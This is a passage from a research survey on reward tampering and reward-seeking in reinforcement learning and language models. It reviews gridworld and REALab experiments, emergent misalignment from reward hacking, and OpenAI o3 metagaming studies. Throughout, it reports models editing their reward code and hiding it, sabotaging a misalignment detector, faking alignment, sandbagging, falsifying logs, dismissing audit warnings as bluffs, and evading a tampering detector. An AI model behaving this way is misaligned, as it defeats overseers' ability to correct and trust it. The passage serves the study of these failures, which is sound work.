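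MONA does not prevent single-step hacks, such as code that hard-codes the answers to the tests. Lindner agreed with Filan that MONA mostly addresses outer alignment. It removes a reason for training to favour models that prepare for later reward, but a model could still prepare for it because of a goal acquired in some other way. Experiments by Krueger and colleagues also suggest that if developers trained many MONA agents and kept those with the highest total reward, this selection could restore some of the incentive that myopic training had removed.

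## Agents that can alter their own reward signal

One agent blocked a camera to collect a reward twice, interfering with the process that scored it. In Hubinger's side-channel test, an agent can only read its reward. An agent that can alter the signal can cause a false reading, and the training updates usually use that reading.

An agent's behaviour is harder to interpret when it can alter its own reward signal. If altering the signal raises the reward used for updates, training strengthens that action like any other rewarded action, and an agent that does it has learned what its training rewarded. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) accordingly describe their work in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* as solely about outer alignment. Hubinger, whose list concerned inner alignment, admitted to not being that excited about tampering research in general.

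### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, use a small gridworld in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want only diamonds. Two tiles hold the numbers $\Theta_d$ and $\Theta_r$, each either +1 or −1, and on every step the agent observes the reward

$$R_t = \Theta_{d}\,(\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta_{r}\,(\text{rocks in goal area})$$

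Stepping on a tile flips its number. Another tile represents the user, who sets the rule to +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks whenever the agent visits. The rule is wrong at the start, rewarding rocks instead of diamonds. With one diamond and two rocks on the grid, the agent's main options are:

| Plan | Rule for diamonds | Rule for rocks | Observed reward per step | Intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
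| Visit the user, bring in the diamond | +1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Avoid the user, bring in both rocks | −1 | +1 | 2 | −2 |
| Set both numbers to +1, bring in everything | +1 | +1 | 3 | −1 |

An agent that maximises observed reward will alter its reward rule if the episode is long enough. Suppose the honest plan takes 10 steps to complete and then earns 1 per step, while altering the rule takes 22 steps and then earns 3 per step, with no reward before completion in either case. In an episode of 25 steps, the honest plan earns 15 and altering the rule earns 9. In an episode of 50 steps, they earn 40 and 84. Altering the rule earns more reward in any episode longer than 28 steps.

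In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter describe an earlier version in which the agent could push a word to make the rule reward rocks instead of diamonds. This increased its reward because there were more rocks than diamonds. They compared a standard agent with one of a different design, called a *current-RF agent* (RF stands for reward function). The standard agent quickly discovered the trick, and its observed reward made it seem the better performer, but it did much worse when measured by diamonds.

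At each step $k$, a current-RF agent scores its plans with its current reward function, maximising $\sum_t R(S_t; \Theta_k)$. A standard agent maximises $\sum_t R(S_t; \Theta_t)$, which scores each state with the reward function in place at that time. The current-RF agent therefore gains nothing extra from a plan to change its reward function later.

The agent will still protect its present rule if it foresees that its later actions would follow any new one. In the gridworld, such an agent avoids both the user and the tiles, and gathers rocks. An agent that plans as though it will always follow the present rule has no reason to avoid the user, and ends up gathering diamonds. Both agents hold their goal by reference to a rule in their environment, but only the second lets the user correct it. So holding a goal by reference does not guarantee corrigibility when the agent can influence what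 the goal refers to.

The analysis assumes an agent that maximises a stated objective, so we can't use it to determine whether a network trained on the altered reward has that objective. The network might have learned only a route that crosses a certain tile before reaching the rocks.

### Feedback that the agent can push around

In an ordinary model of the gridworld, the tiles with the numbers would be squares like any others, and nothing would mark a visit to them as tampering. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, built the distinction into a formal model called a *Corrupt Feedback MDP*. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard model of a reinforcement-learning task.) At step $t$ the agent takes an action $A_t$ and can also send a query $K_t$, such as a question about a possible action. The designer's feedback function $\delta$ answers, and a corruption function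 $c$ determines what reaches the agent:

$$D_{t+1} = \delta(S_t, K_t), \qquad \tilde D_{t+1} = c(S_{t+1}, K_t, D_{t+1})$$

Here $D$ is the feedback the designer meant to give and $\tilde D$ is the feedback the agent observes. The corruption depends on the new state, so the agent's action can affect it. In a Corrupt Feedback MDP, the agent trains on $\tilde D$, but a separate reward function $r(S_t, A_t)$, which the agent cannot influence, scores its performance. Most of the earlier experiments used one reward for both training and scoring.

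REALab puts this model into a simulated 3D world. All feedback passes through *registers*, physical objects that the agent can move. A register is usually two blocks whose distance apart along one axis encodes a number. To send a reward of 1, the program places the offset block one unit from the base block's original position. If the agent has already moved the base block 20 units in the opposite direction, the agent reads 21 instead, and later readings will also be inflated. But moving the offset block distorts only the next reading.

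Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, tested several designs on a task where small apples are worth 1 and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10 and ends the episode. They counted an episode as tampering if the intended and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
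|---|---|---|
| Trained on a secure reward | 6% | 14.8 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

The agent trained on a secure reward gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% roughly measures how often an agent moves them by accident. The standard agent went straight to the registers and ignored the apples. Results are averages of two training runs. The standard agents varied by about 20 percentage points between runs, much less than the gap between their 78% and the secure-reward agent's 6%.

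When Uesato and colleagues tried their detector on a standard agent that had not trained against it, the detector caught every episode with tampering. An agent that did train against it still got its reward by tampering, but learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

### Why separating the question from the action helps

Like MONA agents, the approval agents in the table optimised each step separately for an overseer's approval, so they had no incentive to prepare for later tampering. They gathered apples as intended until their path passed close to a register, then picked it up because doing so immediately raised the approval they observed.

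*Decoupled approval* removes this remaining incentive. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It performs one and asks the overseer about the other, and the update changes only the probability of the action the agent asked about.

Suppose the overseer gives 1 for taking an apple and 0 for moving a block, but moving a block adds 10 to the next feedback. An ordinary approval agent observes 1 after taking an apple and 10 after moving a block, so it learns to move blocks. Now suppose a decoupled agent takes each action half the time and independently chooses which action to ask about. When it asks about taking an apple, the feedback is 1 or 11, depending on which action it took, for an average of 6. When it asks about moving a block, the feedback is 0 or 10, for an average of 5. Taking an apple still averages 1 more than moving a block, because the false bonus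 is equally likely to be added to feedback about either action.

The proof for policy gradients follows the same reasoning. If the corruption adds an amount $c_{s'}$ that depends on the new state but not on the query $k$, the expected update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k) + c_{s'})\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big]$$

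The last expectation is always zero, because the probabilities of all the actions must sum to 1. Only the overseer's real judgment remains.

Uesato and colleagues consider the assumption about corruption too strong for many real settings. An action might raise feedback only for questions about itself. If moving a block added 10 only when the agent asked about moving blocks, the average answers in the example would be 1 for the apple and 5 for the block, and the agent would learn to tamper. But if it initially moved blocks less than 10% of the time, the average for the block would be below 1, and the agent would still learn to choose the apple. The method also requires an overseer who can judge actions the agent never takes. In the experiments, that overseer was a network trained with access to the true rewards.

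The learning algorithm affects tampering, as does the feedback. The Q-learning version needs a correction for asking about some actions more often than others. Without this correction, the tampering rate rose from 12% to 19% with the same feedback function.

Uesato and colleagues leave open whether a policy trained without an incentive to tamper might still do so in a new situation. The tampering rates also don't show what goal the standard agent learned. In REALab the agent observes the register reading, so researchers could test this by freezing the agent and stopping the blocks from affecting the reading. If the agent kept carrying the blocks, it would have learned a habit. If it stopped once the reading failed to rise, and tried other ways to raise it, the reading would much more plausibly be its goal.

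### Language models and the reward file

A language model that can edit files can tamper with its own reward signal. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) describes an early experiment on whether milder forms of cheating lead to such tampering. The researchers trained a model on a sequence of tasks that each allowed cheating. The first rewarded the model for echoing a user's political views, and a later one let it alter a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. The researchers then tested the model on a final task that they never trained it on, which gave it access to a version of its own training code, including a function that computed reward.

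In 32,768 trials, the model altered the reward function 45 times (0.14%), and in seven of these it also hid the change. A model trained only to be helpful, without the sequence of tasks, made no attempt to alter the reward function in 100,000 trials. At the first model's rate, it would have made about 137 alterations, so chance does not explain the difference.

Training the model to stop flattering users substantially reduced its tampering, though not to zero. Flattery and editing code have almost no actions in common, so a shared tendency probably connected them. That tendency may have been a desire for reward, but it could also have been a readiness to do whatever a situation seemed to invite.

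Readers of the transcripts questioned whether the final task was a fair test. According to the prompt, a separate preference model supplied the model's rewards, and the task was to find out how many rounds of training had taken place. The files did not contain the answer, but they included a reward function that always returned −10, which could not have been part of a working training system. In many of the transcripts, the model concluded that the function was broken, tried to repair it, and told the user. One reader classified 25 cases with an altered reward and judged 14 to have a malign motive, but only six to be both fairly clearly malign and hidden from the user.

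A member of the research team replied that the behaviour was objectionable whatever the motive, since the user had only asked for a count. The researchers later added a discussion of the benign and confused transcripts to the paper. The main finding holds despite this criticism, because the earlier training did make the model more likely to edit the file. But 45 is too high a count of attempts to gain reward. The researchers had also told the model that it was in training and given it a hidden space for reasoning. Anthropic made no claim about how the models then in public use would behave.

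### From coding hacks to wider misalignment

Later experiments trained models directly on tasks that rewarded cheating. *Countdown-Code*, for instance, is a testbed in which a model can either solve a mathematical problem or manipulate the program that tests its answer. This separates the test result from mathematical correctness, much as REALab separates observed feedback from true reward.

The best-known result comes from *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic and Redwood Research. They taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in its prompt or by finetuning it on synthetic documents. Then they trained it by reinforcement learning in programming environments from Anthropic's production training. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to behave badly in ways that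 had earned it no reward, a pattern known as *emergent misalignment*.

The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that the model cooperated with imagined bad actors and pretended to be aligned. When the researchers asked it to help with code for their safety study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. After training on human feedback, the model behaved well in conversation but remained misaligned in programming tasks.

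*Inoculation prompting*, or telling the model during training that the unwanted behaviour is acceptable, worked better. With one such prompt, the model cheated as much as before but showed no more sabotage or other misaligned behaviour than a model that had never learned to cheat. An explicit request to cheat at every opportunity also greatly reduced the wider misalignment, though it taught the model to cheat more often. Strict warnings against cheating produced the most misalignment.

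The researchers propose that permission to cheat breaks an association between cheating and other bad conduct. A model that cheats despite a prohibition may learn that it is the kind of system that does forbidden things, while a model with permission learns only to cheat. If so, the wider misalignment isn't a sign that the model has adopted reward as its goal. Cheating earned reward under every prompt, but the model's behavior in other situations depended on how the prompt described the cheating.

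Inoculation has limits. In other experiments, Anthropic found that longer training sometimes weakened the effect, and that it may be difficult to choose a good prompt in advance. Zvi, in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, expects the method to work on more capable models but probably not fully on sufficiently advanced ones. Penalising detected cheating is a more direct remedy. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compares two ways of doing this with inoculation, in a small model that could overwrite its tests. The best interventions performed about as well as training in an environment where cheating was impossible.

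### The open-source replication

Outside researchers could not inspect Anthropic's model or training environments. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, March 2026) describes a repeat of the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four openly available models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families. The researchers used competitive programming problems with three deliberate weaknesses in the scoring.

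When the prompt described the weaknesses and told the models not to use them, all four learned to use them under most training settings. When the knowledge came from about 70,000 synthetic documents instead, both Olmo models learned to cheat and both GPT-OSS models did not. Wider misalignment was much less consistent. These are the results for the Olmo models trained on the documents, with two random seeds each:

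| Model | Overall misalignment score | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, seed 1 | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, seed 2 | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, seed 1 | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, seed 2 | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

The evaluation in which a model can frame a colleague accounts for most of the effect. Golechha and colleagues compared these models with others trained the same way in environments where the cheats did not work. Olmo 32B was significantly more misaligned than its comparison model. The evidence for Olmo 7B was weaker, despite its higher scores, because its comparison model had also become more misaligned.

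In the replication, training on documents about cheating raised the misalignment scores of Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B before any reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found no such effect in their model. Some of the misalignment in the replication may therefore come from the documents rather than from rewarded cheating.

The inoculation result didn't clearly replicate either. Olmo 7B learned to cheat under all six prompts tested, and the highest rates of framing colleagues and disrupting monitors occurred with inoculation prompts. However, each prompt had only one run, and all six runs used a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Later runs suggested that this penalty could suppress misalignment. With the penalty, models also tended to cheat after reasoning as if they were solving the problem honestly, so their stated reasoning didn't reliably reveal the cheating.

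The replication differed from the original in many other ways. Its models were probably smaller and had no character training, and it did not mix the synthetic documents with ordinary text. Its judge also used a stricter standard for misalignment, partly because the original judge had misclassified confused answers as malicious. Any of these differences could explain the weaker effect.

### A toolkit of tricks or a drive for reward

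A model can memorise three tricks if there are only three weaknesses to exploit. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (June 2026), Yudelson and Ivanov tried to make that harder by training GPT-OSS 120B and another open model, Kimi K2.5, on varied programming environments in which no intended trick worked everywhere. They did not tell the models that any tricks existed. Both models learned to cheat, and GPT-OSS often stated in its reasoning that it was about to do so.

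Yudelson and Ivanov then tested the models in new environments. The models cheated readily in tasks similar to their training but often missed easy opportunities elsewhere. If they had acquired a general drive for reward, Yudelson and Ivanov would have expected fairly even gains wherever there was a reward to exploit. In a maze task, a model could search the files, find the reward function and see that it was exploitable. The models seldom looked, though they exploited the function on the few occasions when they found it. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had learned a wide range of tricks and a weak drive to use them.

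Some evidence suggests that the models learned more than memorised tricks. In a task about acquiring extra computer processors, which was not part of training, one model became steadily more inclined to cheat as training went on, and it found methods the researchers had not expected. A model that fails to search may also still be pursuing reward but be poor at exploring. These models were trained with a slight penalty for long answers, which could have discouraged exploration.

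Neither model became broadly misaligned during this training. Their scores on MacDiarmid and colleagues' six evaluations stayed close to zero, except that Kimi sometimes failed the one about disrupting a monitor, as it had before training. Adding strict warnings against cheating partway through training reduced the cheating only briefly and did not lead to broader misalignment. Both models were capable of broad misalignment, since they developed it when Yudelson and Ivanov finetuned them on insecure code. A reader of their post reported knowing of several unpublished, failed attempts to produce emergent misalignment through reward hacking. If that is right, the published successes make the effect look more reliable than it is.

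## A grader's preference placed in a language model's prompt

The models that Yudelson and Ivanov trained seldom looked for a reward function, so it remained unclear what they would have done if told from the start what earned reward. An experimenter can supply this information in the prompt, which then serves as an information channel like the reward display in Hubinger's 2019 test. A language model needs no practice using this channel, because it can already interpret the word "reward". The experimenter can also make the stated reward conflict with the user's request.

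### An even number or an odd one

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reduces this conflict to the choice of a single number. The user asks for an even number, but the prompt also contains a stray metadata field with the formula "reward = value % 2". This formula gives the remainder after dividing the answer by 2, so 7 would score 1 and 8 would score 0. The researchers call the share of odd answers the *gaming rate*. It resembles the switching score for Hubinger's test, with the user's instruction in place of the original reward.

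*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) includes a transcript of the reverse case, in which the user asks for an odd number, the grader rewards even ones, and the model disregards the user. If the effect occurs in both directions, a preference for odd numbers can't explain it, but one hand-picked transcript doesn't show how often the model does this.

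The researchers tested three versions of o3, a 2025 OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning, or *chain of thought*, before answering. Two were *checkpoints*, copies saved early and late in reinforcement learning that aimed only to make the model more capable. The third was the production model, which had also gone through safety training. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the other two.

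The test was prompted by the model's behavior during this training run. The model remarked more and more often that it was in an *alignment evaluation*, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The researchers first supposed that these remarks were about whether a scenario was real. But the model would often identify the evaluation correctly, reason at length and then take the misaligned action anyway. Its reasoning seemed to be more about how its answer would be scored. A request for a number has no story that could be real or fake, so it leaves only the question of how the answer will be scored.

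### What each control tests

A formula in a short prompt may look like something the model is supposed to use. To test this explanation, the researchers renamed the field. The model increasingly exploited fields named "score" and "grade" during training, as it did "reward", but not fields named "cost", "loss" or "evaluation". It was therefore responding to the field's meaning, not only to the presence of a formula.

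The versions with a cost or a loss don't show whether the model was minimising it, because an even number has the lower cost or loss and is also what the user asked for. Testing this would require a user who asks for an odd number. The "evaluation" version is stranger, because a high evaluation is normally good, and a model that pursued any sign of approval should therefore have answered with an odd number there too.

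Rewording the user's instruction changed the gaming rate substantially, but the late checkpoint still had the highest rate of the three versions. The differences between versions are therefore more informative than any single rate, which depends partly on the phrasing.

The hint might also work only because it is easy to see, so the researchers rewrote it in Brainfuck, a notoriously hard-to-read programming language with eight one-character commands. The program prints the formula letter by letter, first counting up to 114, the code for "r", and then subtracting 13 to get 101, the code for "e". The late checkpoint worked through this entirely in its chain of thought and then followed the hint. The decoding alone proves little about the model's goals, since it might try to solve any puzzle it is given. Following the hint is stronger evidence, because the model could have decoded it and still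 given the user an even number.

Another explanation is that the model was confused and took the field as a sign of what the user wanted. The researchers therefore told it that exploiting the hint would be misaligned, then told it more and more emphatically and specifically that they did not want this. The late checkpoint still sometimes exploited the hint. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar result. Telling models not to exploit particular features of their environment greatly reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it. In four pairs of open-source models, reinforcement learning for reasoning raised the rate of such exploits by 32% to 170%, so the trend is not unique to o3.

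Finally, the researchers announced that they would check a certain percentage of answers for compliance with the user's instructions. The model reacted somewhat to the percentage, but it was willing to exploit the hint even when a check was almost certain. This surprised the researchers, though the notice mentioned no penalty. Suppose an even answer earns 0, an odd answer earns 1 if nobody checks it, and an odd answer that someone checks earns $-c$. If the share of answers checked is $q$, an odd answer earns on average

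$$(1-q) - qc, \quad \text{which is positive when} \quad q < \frac{1}{1+c}$$

With a penalty of 1, following the hint raises the expected reward as long as the researchers check fewer than half of the answers. With no penalty, it does so at any audit rate below 100%. A model that maximized only the stated reward would therefore still follow the hint at an audit rate of 99%, unless it assumed that getting caught carried a penalty.

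In a stronger version, the prompt included a warning that a human would review the reasoning behind any answer that violated the user's instructions. The late checkpoint still sometimes exploited the hint, often after concluding that the warning was a bluff. In one chain of thought, it guessed that the dataset was too large for anyone to review.

One limit, which the researchers point out, is that they could not write in the prompt that an odd number would lead to the model's shutdown and then assume that the model would act as if this were true. Every sentence in the prompt, including threats and prohibitions, is open to interpretation. The controls measure which interpretation the model leans towards and how that changes with training.

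### Reasoning about the grader

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, which OpenAI published in March, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied the same training run in richer scenarios. The term *metagaming* comes from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move inside it. For a language model, Schoen and Nitishinskaya define it as reasoning about feedback or oversight mechanisms "outside of the narrative of the scenario". In one scenario, the model faces an impossible programming task and may falsely claim to have finished it. It reasons about whether hidden tests will run after it submits its code, and whether they would catch its workaround.

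Metagaming is broader than awareness of an alignment evaluation. A model can metagame without a settled belief about whether it is in training, in a test or in use, and it can be wrong about what earns reward. On alignment evaluations, explicit awareness of being in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6% of samples over a stretch of training that contained no alignment tasks. On difficult engineering tasks, that awareness stayed at zero. Metagaming, as measured by an automated monitor of the chain of thought, increased on both.

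Schoen and Nitishinskaya checked whether the increase in metagaming was a by-product of longer reasoning, since a model that reasons for longer will mention most things more often. They used a scenario called Log Falsification, which tests whether a model with a strongly worded goal will falsify a log after recording measurements above a permitted limit. The share of samples with metagaming rose steadily during training, while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same.

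The researchers also varied the incentive. In a test of *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance, the prompt told the model that it was being evaluated and that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment. The model reasoned more and more about the evaluation over training. When the researchers reversed the rule, so that scoring below the threshold would block deployment, this reasoning did not increase. Both prompts announced an evaluation, so the announcement alone did not cause the increase. The model apparently reasoned about the purpose of the test when doing its best would have an unwelcome result.

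Besides talking about graders, the model searched its environment more often for one it assumed was there. Yet its actions did not always change with its reasoning. In a survey about power, the model first gave private answers and then had to submit a copy to a safety board, which gave it a reason to falsify its answers. It considered more and more theories of what the survey rewarded, but its rate of misaligned actions was high from the start and showed no significant net change.

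The pattern differs from the emergent misalignment that MacDiarmid and colleagues reported. The model rarely succeeded at reward hacking during this stretch of training, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya found no misaligned behaviour on two of the evaluations from that earlier work. Reasoning about reward can therefore become more common even when training has little successful cheating to reinforce. Thinking about what a grader will check probably also helps with many honest tasks.

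### From late training to deployment

Safety training came between the late checkpoint and production o3, and its effect varied widely across tests. The rate of metagaming fell only slightly on the impossible programming task, from 62.1% to 58.3%. On Log Falsification, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In the sandbagging test, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

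The model's score on Log Falsification may have dropped because it learned to keep honest records for the intended reasons, or because it learned not to write down its thoughts about the grader. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell which. They also saw reasoning about reward increase again when safety-trained models received further capabilities training, though they did not examine this closely.

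A chain of thought that doesn't mention the grader is weak evidence that the model isn't thinking about it. Højmark and colleagues describe two findings by Anthropic about its own models. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads the network's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where the prompt did not mention grading and the model never wrote about it. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. The second result is stronger because it shows that the representation affected what the model did.

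Højmark and colleagues ran tests they had designed for reward-seeking on two checkpoints from the o3 run. The checkpoints expressed reasoning about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but ended with an action aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so at least 7% of transcripts ended in such an action without any stated reasoning about the grader.

Metagaming appears to be rare in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of conversations in a sample of OpenAI's internal coding traffic and in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample from ChatGPT. The two rates come from different models and aren't comparable. The true rates could be higher because the samples include only what the models wrote down.

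### Is there an outside to the scenario?

Critics of the definition of metagaming have objected mainly to its phrase about the scenario's narrative. One critic argued that players of a tabletop game agree on what lies outside the game because they have read the rulebook, whereas a language model has only the prompt. Suppose two people send it nearly identical programming tasks. One thinks the model should ignore the grading, and the other expects it to think about what a good grade would require. The same chain of thought would be metagaming in the first case but not in the second. The model can tell the cases apart only by thinking about who wrote the prompt and why, which is already reasoning from outside the scenario.

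The critic's main example was a transcript in which the model had to say whether a text was part of a process developers use to oversee its behaviour. The model tried to work out who had written the question and which dataset it came from. The critic considered this a sensible reaction to a badly worded question that was itself about oversight.

One of the researchers replied that the example was meant to show how hard it is to classify such reasoning as aligned or misaligned, and that the study had explicitly said metagaming is not harmful in itself. The researcher agreed that the concept needs a better definition, but pointed to clearer cases, where the model considers a monitor that isn't mentioned in its task.

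The criticism makes the percentages harder to interpret, since another judge might draw the boundary elsewhere and get different ones. It matters less for the finding that metagaming increased, because a vague standard applied the same way to every checkpoint would not by itself produce a steady rise.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya's definition of metagaming also bears on the request for a number. It excludes cases where the scenario openly provides all the available information about feedback, as the metadata field arguably does. On that reading, a model is metagaming if it decides the human reviewers are a bluff, but not if it only calculates which number earns reward.

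### Confusion about the goal

A model can be both confused and reward-seeking if it seeks reward but is wrong about what earns it. Højmark described an example in an online discussion of related work. After training against scheming, a model received further capabilities training and began to work out what its tests were for and how they were graded instead of addressing the tasks directly. In the sandbagging test, it often performed poorly because it had concluded that it was supposed to. Højmark and colleagues had called this behaviour "reward process sycophancy" in an earlier draft.

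The o3 checkpoint sometimes reasoned similarly, persuading itself to take misaligned actions by arguing that the developers wanted to see whether it was cunning enough. A model that reasons this way can treat a prohibition as part of the challenge. The emphatic prohibitions in the number test are therefore evidence that the model didn't simply think the user would like an odd number, but they are weaker evidence against it having misread the whole exercise.

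Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that the late checkpoint's chain of thought was sometimes so elaborate that they could not tell whether the model believed it was in a test. The model also developed its own vocabulary, in which words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" increasingly referred to oversight from outside the scenario. In the five scenarios the researchers studied most closely, it mentioned "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI". It used "Redwood", apparently after the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, for almost anything connected with safety or evaluation.

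Changes in behaviour across prompts are better evidence than any one transcript. A model that was generally confused about metadata would have no obvious reason to exploit a score and ignore a cost, or to do this more as it became more capable. Reward-seeking explains both findings, at least for this kind of prompt. But the test shows only that the model gave weight to a stated reward, which a model can do for more than one reason.

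### Reward as an end or as a means

A *terminal* reward-seeker wants reward for its own sake, while an *instrumental* one, like the deceptive system that Hubinger and colleagues described, wants it as a means to some other goal. The instrumental kind is more worrying because it may stop behaving well once reward no longer serves that goal.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes an *honest test* that could in principle separate the two. Developers truthfully offer a model full control of its own parameters and training process inside an isolated container. A model that cares only about reward in the current episode should set its reward to the maximum, even if it expects the developers to cancel its deployment afterwards. A model with longer-term plans should decline. The test works only if the model believes the offer, and it may well suspect that the developers will train it to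 behave differently.

In the discussion beneath *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a commenter argued that the number test already works somewhat like an honest test, because a model that follows such a blatant hint reveals its misalignment for a trivial gain. A schemer, a model that behaves well in training to gain power later, would be foolish to do this, since developers can easily find ways to train the behaviour away. The late checkpoint was therefore probably close to a pure seeker of reward in the current episode.

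One of the researchers disagreed, saying that nobody could tell which kind of model it was. The checkpoint had only been through capabilities training, so nothing had yet pushed it to appear aligned, and following the hint might not have seemed risky. It often reasoned that nobody would catch it or that the developers wanted the odd number. Even a model with a long-term goal might have learned to seek reward by habit, because this had worked throughout its training. The researcher also doubted that developers would respond to an odd number with the heavy retraining that could remove a deeper goal, and without that threat a schemer would have little to fear from giving one.

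The commenter was not persuaded, and still thought that following the hint would be a very bad idea for a coherent schemer. The researcher also thought it unlikely that this model was coherently pursuing a hidden long-term goal, but because it wasn't capable enough at long tasks. The odd answer itself is weak evidence, since a terminal reward-seeker would give it and so would an instrumental one that saw no danger in doing so.

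They also disagreed about why production o3 followed the hint less often. The commenter thought safety training had mostly removed the behaviour for the right reasons, since OpenAI had probably not trained the model on prompts like this one. The researcher replied that when production o3 declined to exploit the hint, it wrote consistently and at length about being in an alignment evaluation. The researcher was confident that this awareness affected the model's answers, but had not yet tested this by resampling parts of the reasoning to see whether the answer changes.

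### When the model recognises the test

Recognising a test can push a model's answer in either direction. The model will give the odd number if it treats the exercise as a test of cunning, and the even number if it treats it as a test of obedience. In the second case, a model seeking the tester's approval will appear not to be seeking reward.

Højmark and colleagues put conflicting preferences about programming style into a prompt. One model reasoned that it should follow the users' preference because graders would reward that choice. Another decided that the grader's stated preference was a trap and followed the preference of OpenAI's leadership instead. GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, treated the difference between the grader's and users' preferences as a test and submitted code in the users' style.

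Højmark and colleagues also counted how often a model both said that it recognised a test of its preferences and then went against the grader's stated preference. This was rare in the o3 checkpoints and much more common in GPT-5.5, but only when the preference appeared in the user's message. GPT-5.5 did not metagame more than the late o3 checkpoint overall, so the difference was in how it acted on such thoughts. The count is conservative because it misses any model that recognises the test without saying so. Even in the transcripts it includes, the model usually wrote many other things as well, and the researchers could seldom say with confidence that recognising the test had caused the choice.

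Whether a model thinks it is in a test or in real use may also be the wrong question. Schoen and Nitishinskaya tried to change the behaviour of the late checkpoint and production o3 by shifting their internal activity along a direction that contrasts "evaluation" with "deployment". The results were mixed, and in some scenarios shifting it either way removed the misaligned actions. This supports their view that the late checkpoint reasoned about oversight in general and did not depend on a clear distinction between the two settings.

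If a model can guess what the experiment is for, a falling gaming rate may therefore mean either that the model cares less about reward or that it has a better idea of what the experimenters want to see. Any stated preference gives the model a clue to the experiment's purpose. Højmark and colleagues therefore used finetuning to change a model's beliefs about its grader, which leaves no statement in the prompt to arouse suspicion.

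## Changing what a language model believes its grader rewards

Højmark and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and at OpenAI finetuned models on thousands of invented documents about what the models' grader rewards. They then gave the models programming tasks that did not mention what the grader rewards and looked for changes in the models' work.

The design resembles Hubinger's 2019 test but replaces the false display with a false belief. This is harder for the model, which has to recall the belief and recognize that it applies to the task.

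The researchers measure reward-seeking as *causal sensitivity*, meaning how much a model's behaviour would change if its beliefs about the grader changed. By this measure, a model is not reward-seeking if it earns high reward by habit, with no notion of a grader, or if it often thinks about graders but ignores what they want. The measure is specific to a kind of task, because a model may consider its grader when it writes code but not when it chats.

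### A false world in 4,600 documents

*Synthetic document finetuning* (SDF) is a technique for changing a model's beliefs. The researchers write several paragraphs describing a world in which the target belief is true. A language model extracts separate facts from this description and expands them into about 4,600 documents, such as blog posts, internal memos, news articles and academic papers. The model under test then trains on these documents by predicting each next piece of text, as in its original training.

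Most of the beliefs concerned three points of Python style. A programmer can build a list in one expression, called a list comprehension, or item by item in a for-loop. Text can go in single or double quotation marks. Code can catch errors and carry on, or stop as soon as something is wrong. No option is the correct one, so a change of style is unlikely to come from the model's beliefs about what makes a program work.

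The documents describe what the grader rewards but do not show AI models acting on it, because descriptions of AI behaviour can change a model's behaviour directly. Hu, Wright and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, demonstrated this in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* by training models on one of two sets of documents. In one set, Anthropic's model Claude often hacks its reward, and in the other it never does. Neither set included demonstrations of hacking.

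Some models were trained on text that described Claude as reward hacking, and others on text that said it does not. After further training that rewarded only the format of answers, the first group flattered users more, reasoned more deceptively and occasionally tried to overwrite the tests for their code. The second group showed no change or did these things less. More realistic training afterwards removed the worst behaviour, but a slight increase in reward hacking remained.

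A model could adopt a style because its documents portray AI models using it, even if it isn't trying to earn reward from the grader. Højmark and colleagues checked every world description by hand to avoid this.

### Why one belief is ambiguous

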